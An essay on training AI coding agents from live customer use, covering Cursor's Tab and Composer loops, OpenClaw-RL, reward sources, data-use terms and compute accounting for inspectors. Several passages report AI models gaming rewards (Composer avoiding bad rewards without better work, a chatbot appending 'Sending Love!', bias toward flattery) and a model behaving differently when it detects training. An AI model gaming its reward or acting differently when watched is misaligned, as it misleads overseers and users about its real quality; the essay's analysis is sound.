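# Training AI Agents on Live Customer Use, and Whether Compute Accounting Can Detect It

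## Episodes, rewards and the reasons for counting compute

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, search a codebase, run commands and read the output. Companies sell these agents to programmers, and every session leaves a log of what the customer asked for, what the agent did and how the customer reacted. The developer can then use the log for reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat actions that score well. Deployment learning means updating a model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) from its sessions with real users. Engineers are interested in it because ordinary customer use supplies the training data. It also matters for proposals to inspect AI development, because some of them rely on distinguishing computation that trains models from computation that serves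 customers.

### One session, used twice

Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, builds an agent called Composer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) includes a request that shows the kind of work the agent does. It came from the company's own engineers, though a customer could easily have sent it. A programmer complains that the second and third attempts in a retry loop succeeded, yet the program still ended with an error about three failed attempts. The programmer points to a file and some logs, which also contain unrelated warnings, and asks for a fix. The cause is a bug in a build tool, which translates the code so that an old error persists and reappears after a later attempt has succeeded.

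Suppose a customer sends this request, the agent finds the fault and repairs the code, and the customer keeps the repair. The customer has what they paid for. The developer now also has an episode (or rollout), one complete attempt at a task with all its actions and their results. In Cursor's notation the episode starts from a request x and runs through actions a₁ to a_T, each of which makes one or more tool calls and brings back a response y. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability, given everything so far:

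π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

The agent draws its next action from these probabilities, so the same request can lead to different actions, and training depends on that variation. The reward is the number the developer assigns to an action or an episode, and training adjusts the agent to earn higher rewards. In deployment learning, the reward has to come from what customers do. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe collecting users' responses and turning them into reward signals.

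An update then changes the weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces the family of methods to one line:

change in weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here a is an action and s is the situation in which the agent took it. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. Ψ is a score for how well things went, often the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward. Suppose the average session earns 0.6 and the session with the repaired retry loop earns 1. Then Ψ is 0.4, and the update makes the actions in that session somewhat more likely. A session that earned 0 would have a Ψ of −0.6, and its actions would become less likely.

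One step in Lambert's derivation shows why a real customer can take the place of a simulator. The probability of a whole episode is the probability of the request, multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the probability of each response from the outside world. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the policy's terms contain the weights, so the other terms have zero gradient. The developer therefore needs only a record of situations, actions and rewards, not a formula for how customers behave or what a log file will contain.

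After the update, the developer saves the new weights as a checkpoint, tests it and can start serving it. The next sessions come from that checkpoint, and they are on-policy data as long as it is also the version about to be updated. The derivation assumes on-policy data because it averages over episodes that the current policy produces. Logs from an older version can still be used if the developer reweights each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but Lambert warns that updates can become destructively large when the ratio is far from 1. Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for the speed of Cursor's loop, which takes about five hours from sessions to new checkpoint.

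### Imitating and acting

Supervised fine-tuning is the older and simpler way to adapt a model. The developer collects examples of good work and trains the model to give every word in them a higher probability. For agents, *SENTINEL* (2026) contrasts this method, which imitates episodes generated by another policy, with agentic reinforcement learning, which uses the agent's own interaction with an environment. The calculation in plain supervised fine-tuning does not include whether the repair worked.

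*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes agentic reinforcement learning from the kind developers first applied to chatbots. In the earlier kind, an episode was one prompt and one answer, and a person or another model scored the answer. An agentic episode has many steps. The agent sees only part of the situation (for example, the file it has opened but not the fault in the build tool), its actions change that situation, and the reward can stay at zero until the task is complete. Training raises the expected sum of rewards over the whole episode, and the developer may choose to discount later rewards.

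In the retry-loop case, a decision to inspect the translated code earns no reward until the repair works. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) treats this delay as the defining change. The delay also makes the learning signal crude. Cursor, for example, applies the final reward of a simulated episode to everything the model wrote in it, useful or not, so only an average over many episodes can separate the useful steps from the useless ones.

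Supervised fine-tuning can amount to reinforcement learning. A developer could keep only the sessions that pleased customers and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those. If the sessions came from the current checkpoint, the result is the update above with Ψ set to 1 for the sessions kept and 0 for the rest. An inspector who searched only for software labelled "reinforcement learning" would miss this training.

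### What a tools-only rule would require

A law or treaty might permit AI tools but forbid general autonomous agents. To enforce it, an inspector would have to tell which kind of system a developer is making. Looking inside the finished model will not settle this, because current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to verify them reliably to other parties, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Behavioural tests help more, but they cover only the models the developer hands over and the tasks the inspector thinks to try.

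Zhang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the critical mechanism that turns planning, tool use and memory into adaptive agentic behaviour. If they are right, an inspector under a tools-only rule should look for agentic reinforcement learning, meaning long episodes with tool calls that are scored by outcome and followed by changes to the weights.

Their claim is the thesis of a survey, not a measurement, and a body of work disputes it. According to Cursor's summary of that work, reinforcement learning often just concentrates probability on solutions the model could already reach. In Cursor's own training run, however, both the average score and the score for the best of several attempts rose, which suggests that the model came to solve problems it had previously missed. This is one company's evidence about its own product. I think the dispute matters less for a tools-only rule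 than it first appears to.

A model that completes a long task once in fifty tries is hardly an autonomous agent, but it may well become one by learning to complete the task most of the time, even if every solution was already within its reach.

A harder problem with the rule is that finding agentic reinforcement learning would not by itself prove a breach. Cursor, for example, trains Composer this way and sells it as a tool for programmers. An inspector who found such training would have reason to ask how general the resulting agent is.

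### Why inspectors turned to chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out a detailed design for checking training through hardware. The largest training runs of the time used hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which left physical evidence. Shavit compared this with nuclear energy, where the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, and inspectors check how states use them. In his design, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, developers would keep records that let an inspector verify how those weights were produced, and governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

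Shavit already includes the fraction of training steps that use reinforcement learning among the properties an inspector might establish. He also sketches a rule that would apply once a model had received more than a set amount of reinforcement learning for writing code. He acknowledges that the approach does not cover small-scale training.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board later made a similar case for compute (computing power), arguing that frontier AI needs a lot of it, and that it is concentrated in few hands and can be detected, measured and withheld. The board lists the split of compute between training and serving among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Deployment learning makes that split harder to draw, because the same computation both answers the customer and produces training material.

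A large change in behaviour does not always need a large amount of compute, either. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that improved its reasoning. They consider the gain disproportionately large for that amount of compute, but note that R1 is a single case.

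### The two counting rules

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the calculation that produces an answer, each active parameter (or weight) is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token.

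Training also needs a backward pass. *TESSERA v2* (2026) breaks down the compute per token for a single layer with n parameters: 2n FLOP for the forward pass, 2n to work out how the error depends on the layer's inputs, and 2n for how it depends on the weights. The two passes together take about 6N FLOP per token. Both rules go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

The distinction between active and total parameters matters because many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their parts. Cursor reports that the base model of Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any token. Counting all the parameters would overstate the compute more than thirtyfold. With N at 32 billion, serving takes about 64 billion FLOP per token and training about 192 billion.

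A session in which the model processes 100,000 tokens therefore takes 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to serve and 1.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train on. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak rate close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit format, so the training pass would take one chip about 19 seconds at peak. Real workloads achieve only a share of the peak rate, called utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60% for language-model training. At 40% utilisation, the training pass would take about 48 seconds.

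Both rules leave out the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. By the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, this computation equals the 2N term when the number of tokens in the text is twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent a token inside the model). The longest sequences in Composer 2's preliminary training were 256,000 tokens. At that length, the omitted computation would exceed the 2N term in a standard dense model with a width below about 21,000. The rules can therefore understate the compute used in long agent sessions considerably. The ratio of roughly one to three between serving and training is more reliable, since the omitted computation also needs a backward pass.

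### Three meanings of "no extra compute"

The claim that deployment learning needs no extra compute can mean that it needs no extra generation, adds nothing to the developer's bill, or adds no entry to a compute account. The first is broadly right, but the other two need testing.

In simulated training, the developer has to generate a group of attempts at each problem. A customer's session supplies an attempt that the developer had to generate anyway. The developer still has to run each new checkpoint through evaluations, which requires some generation, and a model that judges sessions may write text of its own. How much compute the developer saves depends on how much generation the alternative would require. For AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing itself, Erben and colleagues estimate that generating a move took 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took 10¹¹. A language model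 that makes one attempt and trains on all of it uses more compute for the update (6N) than for generation (2N).

Calculating the gradient requires the inputs to every layer, which a serving system ordinarily has no reason to store, so the update normally repeats the forward pass and uses the full 6N. Training on every token served would therefore add three times the compute used for serving, while training on a hundredth of them would add 3%, not counting scoring and evaluations.

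Whether any of this appears in a compute account depends partly on how the developer classifies the work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the forward passes that generate non-public synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but exclude evaluations and the training of reward models. They also quote a recital of the EU's AI Act that refers to activities "prior to deployment", which is hard to apply to a model that learns while in service. Erben and colleagues propose to count any computation that creates training inputs dependent on the model's current state. On a literal reading of that proposal, a customer's session would be reclassified from serving to training some hours after it took place, and counted at 8N per token.

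A developer could instead record the session as serving and count the update under another category. The total would then change by only a few per cent, and an inspector would have to notice a discrepancy of that size. To decide whether a model crosses a legal threshold, the European Commission accepts estimates of training compute with a 30% error margin.

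## How a live product trains the model it serves

Cursor has published two accounts of deployment learning, the earlier on Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit as they type, and the later on the Composer agent. Both use much the same training loop, though the products differ a good deal.

### From one checkpoint to the next

The loop has seven stages.

1. The developer serves a checkpoint. Customers' requests go in, with whatever code and files the model can see, and answers, edits and tool calls come out.
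2. The developer logs the session. The log holds what the model saw, what it did and what the customer did next. At Cursor this begins in the customer's own editor, where software turns their actions into data. A careful developer also stores the version of the checkpoint and the probability of each action, since reweighting older sessions requires both.
3. The developer attaches a reward. A logged session goes in, and a number comes out for the session or for each action in it. This stage has to wait for the customer. Jackson and colleagues say that most Composer sessions are still short, so feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit.
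4. The developer updates the weights. The scored sessions and the current weights go in, and a new set of weights comes out. Customers' reactions are a noisy guide, so each update needs a large batch of them.
5. The developer tests the result. The new weights go through a set of evaluations, which for Composer include CursorBench, the company's own benchmark of software engineering. What comes out is a decision to release the weights or hold them back.
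6. The developer deploys the new checkpoint, which replaces the old one on the serving computers.
7. The loop repeats with sessions from the new checkpoint.

The stages can also overlap. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes a research framework from Princeton University that answers one request while it scores the previous answer and updates the weights.

Most of Composer's training happens outside live customer use. Cursor first pretrained Composer 2 further to improve its knowledge and coding ability, then trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, Robinson describes the three groups of servers used for the simulated training. One group updates the model, another generates its attempts, and the third runs the tools in a copy of Cursor's workspace.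 A single attempt can take millions of tokens and hundreds of tool calls, and demand on the tools comes in large bursts, unlike demand from customers. Deployment learning needs only the first group, because the product's own servers and the customer's project replace the other two.

The main reason to train on live use is that customers are hard to simulate. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it, and a model that plays the user introduces errors of its own. Simulated computers have a weakness too. Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes work out that its environment is fake, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

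In exchange, the developer gives up control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses the phrase "simulator omnipotence" for the usual position of researchers in this field, who can vary their simulator as they like and generate millions of episodes at almost no cost. A company that learns from customers gets the requests they happen to send, and has to keep the product usable throughout.

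### The precedent in recommendation feeds

Recommendation feeds learned from their users' logs before coding agents did. HackerNoon's *How TikTok-Style Feeds Learn What You Want in Minutes*, which draws on research papers from TikTok and its competitor Kuaishou, describes a similar cycle in which the system collects every like, comment and second of viewing, trains on them and deploys an updated model every few hours. TikTok's researchers found that updating this often made the recommendations measurably more relevant.

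A video feed's model goes stale quickly because people's tastes and the available videos change (concept drift). Programmers' ideas of a good repair change much more slowly, and Cursor updates its model quickly mainly to keep its training data on-policy. Learning from customers' reactions is also harder for an agent, which may take dozens of steps before the customer reacts to any of them. A feed chooses among existing videos and gets a reaction to each one almost at once.

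Code completion falls between the two. The model suggests a small piece of new text, and the programmer accepts or ignores it within seconds. In 2022 Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered GitHub Copilot, an early product of this kind, and found a separate filter that decided whether to show each suggestion. The filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain et al. (2025) guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. Cursor wanted the model itself to learn when to suggest nothing.

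### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and in September 2025 it received over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect enough data for the next update. At a steady rate, 25 to 33 million requests would arrive in that time.

Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

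0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero exactly when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so it is better to show only the first.

The threshold depends on the ratio between the two rewards. One acceptance makes up for three rejections, so the model breaks even when users accept one suggestion in four. Rewards of 3 and −1 would give the same threshold, while 0.5 and −0.5 would raise it to 50%. If an acceptance earned 1 and a rejection earned 0, the model would maximize its reward by always making a suggestion.

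Tab learns when to make suggestions without being given p. If programmers accept 30 of 100 suggestions in some kind of situation, those suggestions earn 22.5 and lose 17.5, for a net reward of 5, so the updates make Tab more likely to suggest something in similar situations. Jain presumes that the model comes to represent the chance of acceptance internally, or at least whether it exceeds 25%, but Cursor leaves the model to learn this during training. The real reward is more complicated, because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

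The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher. The number of accepted suggestions for the same amount of typing therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if the old model had an acceptance rate of 25%, 100 of its suggestions would have produced 25 acceptances and 75 rejections. The new model would make 79 suggestions, with 25 acceptances and 54 rejections. By this measure, almost all of the improvement came from Tab learning to withhold bad suggestions, which is what a reward of this shape should produce. The figures don't show that it learned to write code it could not write before, though a count of acceptances would miss suggestions that became longer or more useful.

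### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions with the current checkpoint, and it can produce a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Cursor serves these checkpoints through Auto, a setting in which it picks the model for the customer. A product name such as "Composer 1.5" can therefore cover many different sets of weights.

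Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time and compares the results. The agent's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, customers sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%.

All these figures come from Cursor, which sells the product, and its post leaves out most of what a reader would need to check them. The post does not give the number of sessions, the length of the test, the margins of error or the starting rates. It also does not identify the learning algorithm, the amount of compute or the customers whose sessions Cursor used, or say whether the percentages are relative. If 100 of every 1,000 sessions used to end in a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would cut that to about 97, while a fall of 3.13 percentage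 points would cut it to about 69.

The smaller change would be hard to detect. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, Cursor would need about 140,000 sessions in each group, or 28 billion tokens across both groups at 100,000 tokens a session. Such a test would probably outlast a single cycle, so Cursor could not confirm each small improvement before moving on to the next. This may be why the fifth stage checks for significant regressions on fixed evaluations rather than trying to prove that every checkpoint is better than the last.

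*SalesLoop* (2026) reports a live test in more detail. The system learns from sales results to rank potential customers for human salespeople, and its developers ran an A/B test for 160 days in two provinces. Sales conversions rose by 4.7% in one province and 8.7% in the other. The larger gain was statistically strong (p = 0.002), but the smaller one only just met the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.047). The developers connect the weaker result with a longer warm-up before the feedback took effect. A system that ranks sales leads is very different from a coding agent, so the result is little help in estimating how much Composer gained. It does show that learning from customers can produce a measurable benefit, and that confirming one may take months.

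In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, online in August 2026, Cursor says it still learns from real users and ships an improved checkpoint "multiple times a day". It also says that 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It does not say how much of that 85% went to simulated sessions and how much to real ones. Training on real users has also had failures, including periods when Composer found ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

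### Continuous updating and periodic training

Many developers train on their customers' conversations months after they happen, rather than in a five-hour loop. They store the conversations and select from them, often to train a different model from the one the customers used. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained on static datasets or paid people to label data, and gave users a new model only every few months.

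Periodic training and continuous updating both change a model's weights using data from real users, so both count as deployment learning. They leave different traces because periodic training is a separate project with a start and an end, while continuous updating adds a small, steady amount of work to running the product.

How long a company keeps data suggests which practice it has in mind. According to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, Anthropic keeps consumers' data for five years if they allow training and for the existing 30 days if they refuse. A loop like Cursor's has little use for a conversation that is even a week old, so a five-year archive makes more sense for training later models, though it does not rule out faster use. Anthropic also promises not to use deleted conversations in future training. This protects customers much better under periodic training than under a loop that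 may have used a conversation by the same evening.

Public statements from 2026 describe more cases of deployment learning but give few details about its speed. GitHub announced in March that it had spent the past year adding interaction data from Microsoft employees to Copilot's training. It says acceptance rates rose in several programming languages but gives no figures. On 24 April it extended the practice to individual customers. The data include which suggestions a user accepted or modified and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, all of which could serve as rewards. GitHub does not say whether it uses them for reinforcement learning or how often it updates the model.

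Other companies sell the loop as a service. Datawizz (2026), a San Francisco start-up, offers to turn a client's production data into training material, test each update against current traffic and release it in stages. For a customer-support agent, a human's edit to a suggested reply becomes evidence of which version is better, and a reopened ticket counts as a bad outcome. The company says clients can adjust how continuous the training is, partly to control costs. Its announcement, a press release, contains no results.

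Of these companies, only Cursor describes a cycle that takes hours. In June 2026 the essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* accused AI laboratories of throwing away their most valuable data by concentrating on simulated tasks. It also gives the argument that learning from deployment may be unnecessary, because a model that can keep six months of work in its context (the text it can take into account at once) might learn a job without any change to its weights. But the essay argues that simulation probably cannot cover every task. Developers can run a thousand copies of a coding task in parallel, but they cannot send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout without being blocked, and building imitation websites takes a lot of labour. Live sessions should be most attractive for tasks like this that are hard to simulate. It is unknown whether the large laboratories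 already train on live sessions for such tasks, since a company could do so without announcing it.

### Whose sessions a developer may use

Terms of service cap the traffic share f, the fraction of served tokens later used in weight updates. The main rules are in Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* and Anthropic's notice of the same title for commercial customers. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the rule for Google's Gemini chatbot. The rule for software that calls Gemini directly is in Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), and a later version keeps it for paying customers.

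| Developer | Individual users | Businesses and developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | May train if Privacy Mode is off | No separate rule |
| GitHub (Copilot) | May train unless the user opts out | Does not train on Business or Enterprise accounts |
| OpenAI | May train unless the user opts out | Does not train unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | May train if the user allows it | Does not train unless the customer opts in |
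| Google (Gemini) | May train while the Keep Activity setting is on | Does not train on paid API use, but may use unpaid traffic |

Paying does not always keep a customer's data out of training. OpenAI trains by default on data from ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers as well as free users, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. Google's 2024 terms for the Gemini API protect paying users' data from training, and give unpaid users the same protection in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Some makers of coding tools are stricter and require customers to opt in before their data is used for training. Zed applies this rule to itself and its AI providers, and JetBrains applies it to training its own models, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Detailed Code-Related Data Collection*.

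The exceptions matter for deployment learning because several concern feedback. If a ChatGPT user has opted out of training but then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic may use material that customers submit through its feedback buttons, even on commercial plans. Sessions with feedback are the easiest to score, and they are also among the sessions developers have the widest permission to use.

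When an individual user works on code from a private repository with Copilot, GitHub can train on the parts that Copilot processes unless the user has opted out. It does not train on the code stored in the repository, a distinction that customers could easily miss.

Zero data retention is stricter than an opt-out. Under Zed's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the provider processes a customer's prompt to produce a response, then discards it. That stops the loop at its second stage, because no log remains to attach a reward to. But the protection is contractual and can have exceptions. Cursor has similar agreements with its providers, but warns that they may store a conversation for investigation if an abuse-detection system flags it.

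The size of f cannot be determined from these terms. If business accounts produced 60% of a coding agent's tokens and gave no permission, and users responsible for a quarter of the remaining tokens opted out, f could be at most 30%. Developers do not publish these proportions in their terms, and a loop may need far fewer tokens than the terms allow.

If Cursor follows its terms, the billions of tokens used in each cycle of Composer's training come only from customers with Privacy Mode off. Companies with confidential code have good reason to turn it on, so Composer may learn mostly from other customers' habits, even though it serves them all. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code differs from the general pattern. Under the current terms, those organisations would first have to let Cursor train on their sessions.

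## Turning users' reactions into rewards

A developer with permission to use a session still has to work out how good the session was. In the retry-loop case, the customer might click a thumbs-up, keep the repair without comment, or write back that the error is still there, and the developer can turn any of these reactions into a number. It can also have a second model grade the whole session, which works even if the customer just closes the editor without reacting.

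| Source of reward | What it measures | When it arrives | What makes it unreliable | Scoring compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating | Whether the user liked an answer | Seconds later or at the end of the conversation, and usually never | Few users rate, and mostly in certain kinds of conversation | None for the rating, but a model has to score unrated sessions |
| Behaviour, such as keeping or undoing an edit | Whether the user kept the work | Seconds for a code completion, hours or days for a finished change | Users change good code for their own reasons and keep bad code they have not checked | Almost none, since ordinary software can compare two versions of a file |
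| Next message or tool result | Whether the last step helped | Seconds for a tool, the user's next turn for a message | A follow-up may be a complaint or simply the next request | A model to interpret messages, but little for error codes and test results |
| Judging model | How well the session meets a written standard | As soon as the session ends | The judge has the same blind spots in every session | Always |

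Random errors in the labels do limited damage. Suppose good work should get a reward of 1 and bad work −1, but 30% of the labels are wrong at random. Good work then gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average and bad work −0.4, so a large enough batch still moves the model in the right direction. Consistent bias does more damage because a larger batch doesn't average it out. If users consistently rate flattery above a correct answer, a larger batch moves the model more reliably toward flattery.

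### Ratings and kept edits

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can attach to its messages. Users attached one to about 0.1% of messages, mostly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. To get a reward for the other messages, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the chance that an answer would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the real reaction rates.

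The team then added this prediction to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised the reaction rate by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The higher weight also reduced helpfulness more. When the team optimised too strongly for the heart reward, the model began ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", since users often leave a heart as they say goodbye. The reward also sometimes penalised justified refusals.

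Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar trouble with thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to early clarifying questions, so a model trained on the ratings favoured long answers over questions. The share of thumbs-up ratings also varied with the type of conversation, and the model could predict ratings from that type rather than from the quality of the answer. The team stopped training directly on these predictions and kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

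Edits that users keep are much more plentiful than ratings. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from public projects whose developers had agreed to share them. Users committed 59.4% of the code the agents wrote (saved it to the project's history) and deleted about 30% before committing.

But a deletion is weak evidence that the code was bad. According to *SWE-Touch* (2026), users changed the project themselves in 59.0% of the sessions in the released SWE-chat data. A developer who sees an altered line has to guess whether the user was rejecting the agent's work or building on it. Kept code is ambiguous evidence too. In sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code, a style known as vibe coding, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% where the agent and user both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues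 point out that the agent may have done better work in the vibe-coding sessions, or users may have checked it less.

### How OpenClaw-RL learns from the next state

Conversation provides even more material. By a model's count, SWE-chat users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) describes the most detailed public design for learning from such reactions, a system for training OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people use it.

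A server hosts the model, and the user's own software sends it requests. Each request carries a session identifier so the server can tell users apart. The server keeps the agent's main replies as training samples and ignores the agent's side jobs, such as organising memory. The next main request contains whatever followed the agent's previous action, such as a user's reply, a tool's output or an error message. Wang and colleagues call this the next state. A separate judging model scores the action and its next state asynchronously, so users never wait for it.

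The evaluative signal is the judge's vote of +1, −1 or 0 on the action. The judge is told to vote +1 if the user says thanks or moves on, or if a tool returns a result without an error. It is told to vote −1 if the user asks for something to be redone, corrected or rephrased, or if the action caused an error. Unclear cases get 0 and produce no evaluative sample. The judge can vote several times, and the majority then decides. The vote is used directly as Ψ, the score in the update rule, because a live request has only one reply and therefore no group average to subtract.

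A vote of −1 gives no indication of what the agent should have done instead. If a user writes that the agent should have checked the file first, the reply also contains a correction. The judge looks for corrections of this kind and condenses any it finds into a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how the model's word choices would have changed had the hint been there from the start. For each candidate token v, at each point in the reply, it computes:

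Δ(v) = log π(v | request + hint) − log π(v | request)

If the hint would have doubled a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, Δ is 0.69, and the update makes that token more likely even without a hint. If the hint would have cut the probability from 0.4 to 0.1, Δ is −1.39. For personal agents, the system limits Δ to between −1 and 1, since a few extreme values could otherwise dominate the update. It does this for the four tokens to which the model gave the highest probability at each position, with more weight on the likelier ones. In effect, the model is its own teacher, and the teacher differs from the student only in seeing the hint.

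A vague or mistaken hint can make this teaching unstable, so the judge writes three, and the system picks the one that changes the model's four most likely tokens the least across the reply. The system adds the losses from the vote and the hint, counting both equally. It updates the model after every 16 samples and sends the new weights to the serving computers. Of the eight GPUs, two served users, two did the scoring and four updated the weights.

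### What the OpenClaw-RL experiments found

The personal-agent experiments used simulated users. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba, played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher working on school mathematics problems. The student rejected answers with formatting such as bold text and numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, served as both agent and judge. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the agent's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row, and averaged the counts over five trials. They compared OpenClaw-RL with versions that used only one of its signals, and with Mem0 and Cognee, which store memories and leave the model's weights unchanged.

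| Method | Sessions needed, one model shared by all three users | Sessions needed, a separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The two signals worked better together than alone. But with a separate model for each user, changing the weights was no faster than keeping notes, although notes take up room in every later request. The choice of hint mattered a lot. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the system needed 12.5 sessions when it selected the hints. With hints picked at random it needed 16.1, slightly more than the 15.8 it needed with votes alone.

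The team also trained agents on benchmark tasks, again without users. Adding the judge's votes on each step to the reward for the final outcome raised the score of an agent that solves mathematics problems with tools from 0.19 to 0.25. It raised the score of an agent that operates a graphical interface from 0.31 to 0.33, but that agent was tested on its training tasks.

These experiments show that the training method works, but they provide much less evidence about real customers. The simulated users had simple, fixed preferences and asked for a rewrite only when the agent had missed one. The judge is instructed to treat every change request as negative feedback, which suits such users well. Real programmers often work differently. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which developers rarely specified the whole task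 at the start and refined their requests as they went.

If the retry-loop customer accepts the repair and then asks the agent to log the number of attempts as well, OpenClaw-RL's judge could easily mark the repair as a failure. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded coding sessions, has a narrower rule. A message does not count as pushback if it gives the next step after finished work or adds information the agent could not have had, but a question can count if it casts doubt on one of the agent's choices. I think this is the better rule for coding, although the judge has to determine what the agent had finished and what information it could have had.

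If the rule for tools gives +1 to every command that runs without an error, an agent could collect rewards by running harmless commands that do nothing for the user.

### How informative natural feedback is

Research on chatbots gives mixed evidence about how much can be learned from users' ordinary replies. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn after the first in 109 real conversations. More than half of these turns contained feedback, most of it negative. Praise was rare. In a collection of conversations from a site where people test chatbots, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get round the model's safety rules, and users were praising the model to encourage it to comply. A developer who rewarded every answer that drew praise would reinforce that compliance.

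Finding the feedback automatically was also difficult. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained none. Today's models would probably do better.

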